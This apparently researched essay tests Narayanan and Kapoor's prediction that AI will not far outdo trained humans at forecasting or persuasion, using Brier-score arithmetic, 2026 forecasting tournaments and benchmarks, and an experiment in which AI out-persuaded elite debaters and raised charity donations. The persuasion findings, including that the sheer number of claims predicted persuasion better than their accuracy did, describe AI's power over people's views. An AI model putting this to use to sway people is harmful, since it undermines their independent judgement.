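The first term is the irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with the information available. The second is the forecaster's own error. For events with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, one who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who always says 50% averages 0.25. It takes about 320 independent questions to tell the perfect forecaster from the one who says 60% with reasonable confidence.

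The irreducible error depends on what information is available. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a large group of events a 70% chance. Someone else then finds a document showing that two-thirds of them have a 95% chance and the rest 20%. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score falls from 0.21 to 0.085. A forecaster can therefore be as accurate as their information allows and still score much worse than someone who knows more.

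Whether a difference of 0.01 matters depends on the decision. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will take it at both 60% and 70%. But suppose a market charges 60p for a contract that pays £1 if an event happens. A bettor who knows the true chance is 70% and stakes a quarter of their money on each of 100 such contracts in turn will end up with almost nine times as much if 70 of them pay out.

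The Brier score can hide important errors about rare events. If the chance of a disaster is 2% and a forecaster says 0.2%, their average score is only 0.0003 worse than if they had said 2%. But a £1 million precaution that would prevent £100 million of damage is worth buying if the chance is 2% and not if it is 0.2%.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't leave people far behind in most work, and irreducible error is central to their case. They predict that AI will far surpass people, as it has in chess, at "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks", because human limitations seldom matter that much. They attribute the gap in chess to speed, which they think matters little in most areas. In many other tasks, they expect irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit".

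They apply this to two tasks. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They acknowledge that these predictions aren't fully precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as poor calibration or limited patience.

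The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. That is a good reply to someone who thinks AI will never become skilled enough at a task. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks the limit is irreducible error, which more skill can't remove, though a more capable AI might find information that today's forecasters lack.

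Narayanan kept to his position in a 2026 conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. According to an interviewer quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), he has also said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. This doesn't contradict the prediction, since AI could do a task without doing it far better than people. But few tasks are specified more precisely than a forecasting question.

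### AI forecasters in 2026

The closest match to the conditions of the forecasting prediction is a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus compared the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with those of leading bots on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means the two groups did equally well and negative scores mean the Pros did better, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% range from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots had scored −20.03 in the previous such comparison, in the second quarter of 2025.

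Ninety-nine questions were too few to tell the teams apart, so the result doesn't prove that they were equal. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. As individuals, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, although Metaculus considers this comparison less reliable than the one between teams.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winner. It adds that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the Cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company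 Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

ForecastBench, another forecasting test, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute argued that the test was not saturated, because the human score is only a reference point and AI may be able to exceed it.

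The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

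ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction platforms, have another weakness as a test of skill, because entrants receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median and the best AI system, beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Two forecasters who both rely heavily on the price will get similar scores however much their own judgement differs.

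### How much room is left in forecasting?

If people are already near the limit in forecasting, AI should level off at about human performance. The results so far are consistent with that, so it is too early to call Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction false. A clear and repeated AI lead over teams of trained people would refute it.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts can already be improved beyond the best available consensus. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on a set of questions from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. This improvement would have been impossible if the consensus had contained only irreducible error.

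The size of a gap in Brier points is hard to judge because nobody knows how much of each score is irreducible. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI at the time, and describes the AI's error as about 50% larger. But if 0.03 of each score were irreducible, the AI's avoidable error would be more than three times the superforecasters'. A similar gap of 0.017 across all the questions equalled about a year of AI progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

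*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much forecasting can still improve. It responds to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on cinema takings. Alexander argues that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so that teams stay evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the Pro forecasters beat a simple baseline by 0.13.

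Alexander then guesses at the limit by assuming that AI will improve on the best people by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The top of the range comes from the handicaps that chess engines can give grandmasters, and there is no particular reason why these should translate into forecasting accuracy. He calls some of the arithmetic "napkin-math" and puts the chance that AI goes far beyond the best people at about 70%.

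AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander is too ready to extrapolate the progress of AI forecasters, and that he would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turned out to be right about irreducible error. A low ceiling in forecasting would indeed be little evidence of a low ceiling in tasks such as mathematics or programming, where chance plays a much smaller part.

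### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a non-political chat with an AI.

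| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

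The rating scale may have hidden part of the difference. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly supportive. The researchers suggest supporters may have had less room to move up the scale.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased the average by 7p.

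Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers who had little at stake. Experienced politicians, salespeople, or anyone the listener already trusts might do better.

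These results don't directly test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. But the results do count against their broader claim that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, since AI changed attitudes in text about 55% more than some of the best debaters in the world did.

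### Handicaps and direct contests

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference between that version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

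The handicap cut the number of checkable factual claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers conclude that AI's advantage probably comes from how much information it can deliver in a conversation.

The slowed AI only tied with the debaters, but the full-speed AI was more persuasive, so the tie did not mean that both sides had reached the limit of persuasion. A test of the slowed AI alone could have suggested that they had. The tie supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters at the same speed. But the full-speed result contradicts their expectation that speed would matter little outside tasks such as chess.

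A natural way to handicap forecasters is to make them predict further ahead. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters could forecast at least 200 days earlier than its other participants and still be as accurate. Testers could compare AI with people in the same way, by making the AI forecast earlier and earlier until both scored the same. A lead of 200 days is easier to understand than a lead of 0.01 Brier points, but measuring it would still take hundreds of questions.

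Other comparisons need new human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect some from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest and has had no response. It also points out that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters in its sense, because Good Judgment's method pools the forecasts of a diverse team.

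Harder kinds of question may separate AI and human forecasters again. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, for example how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before it was published, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test that should measure the gap.
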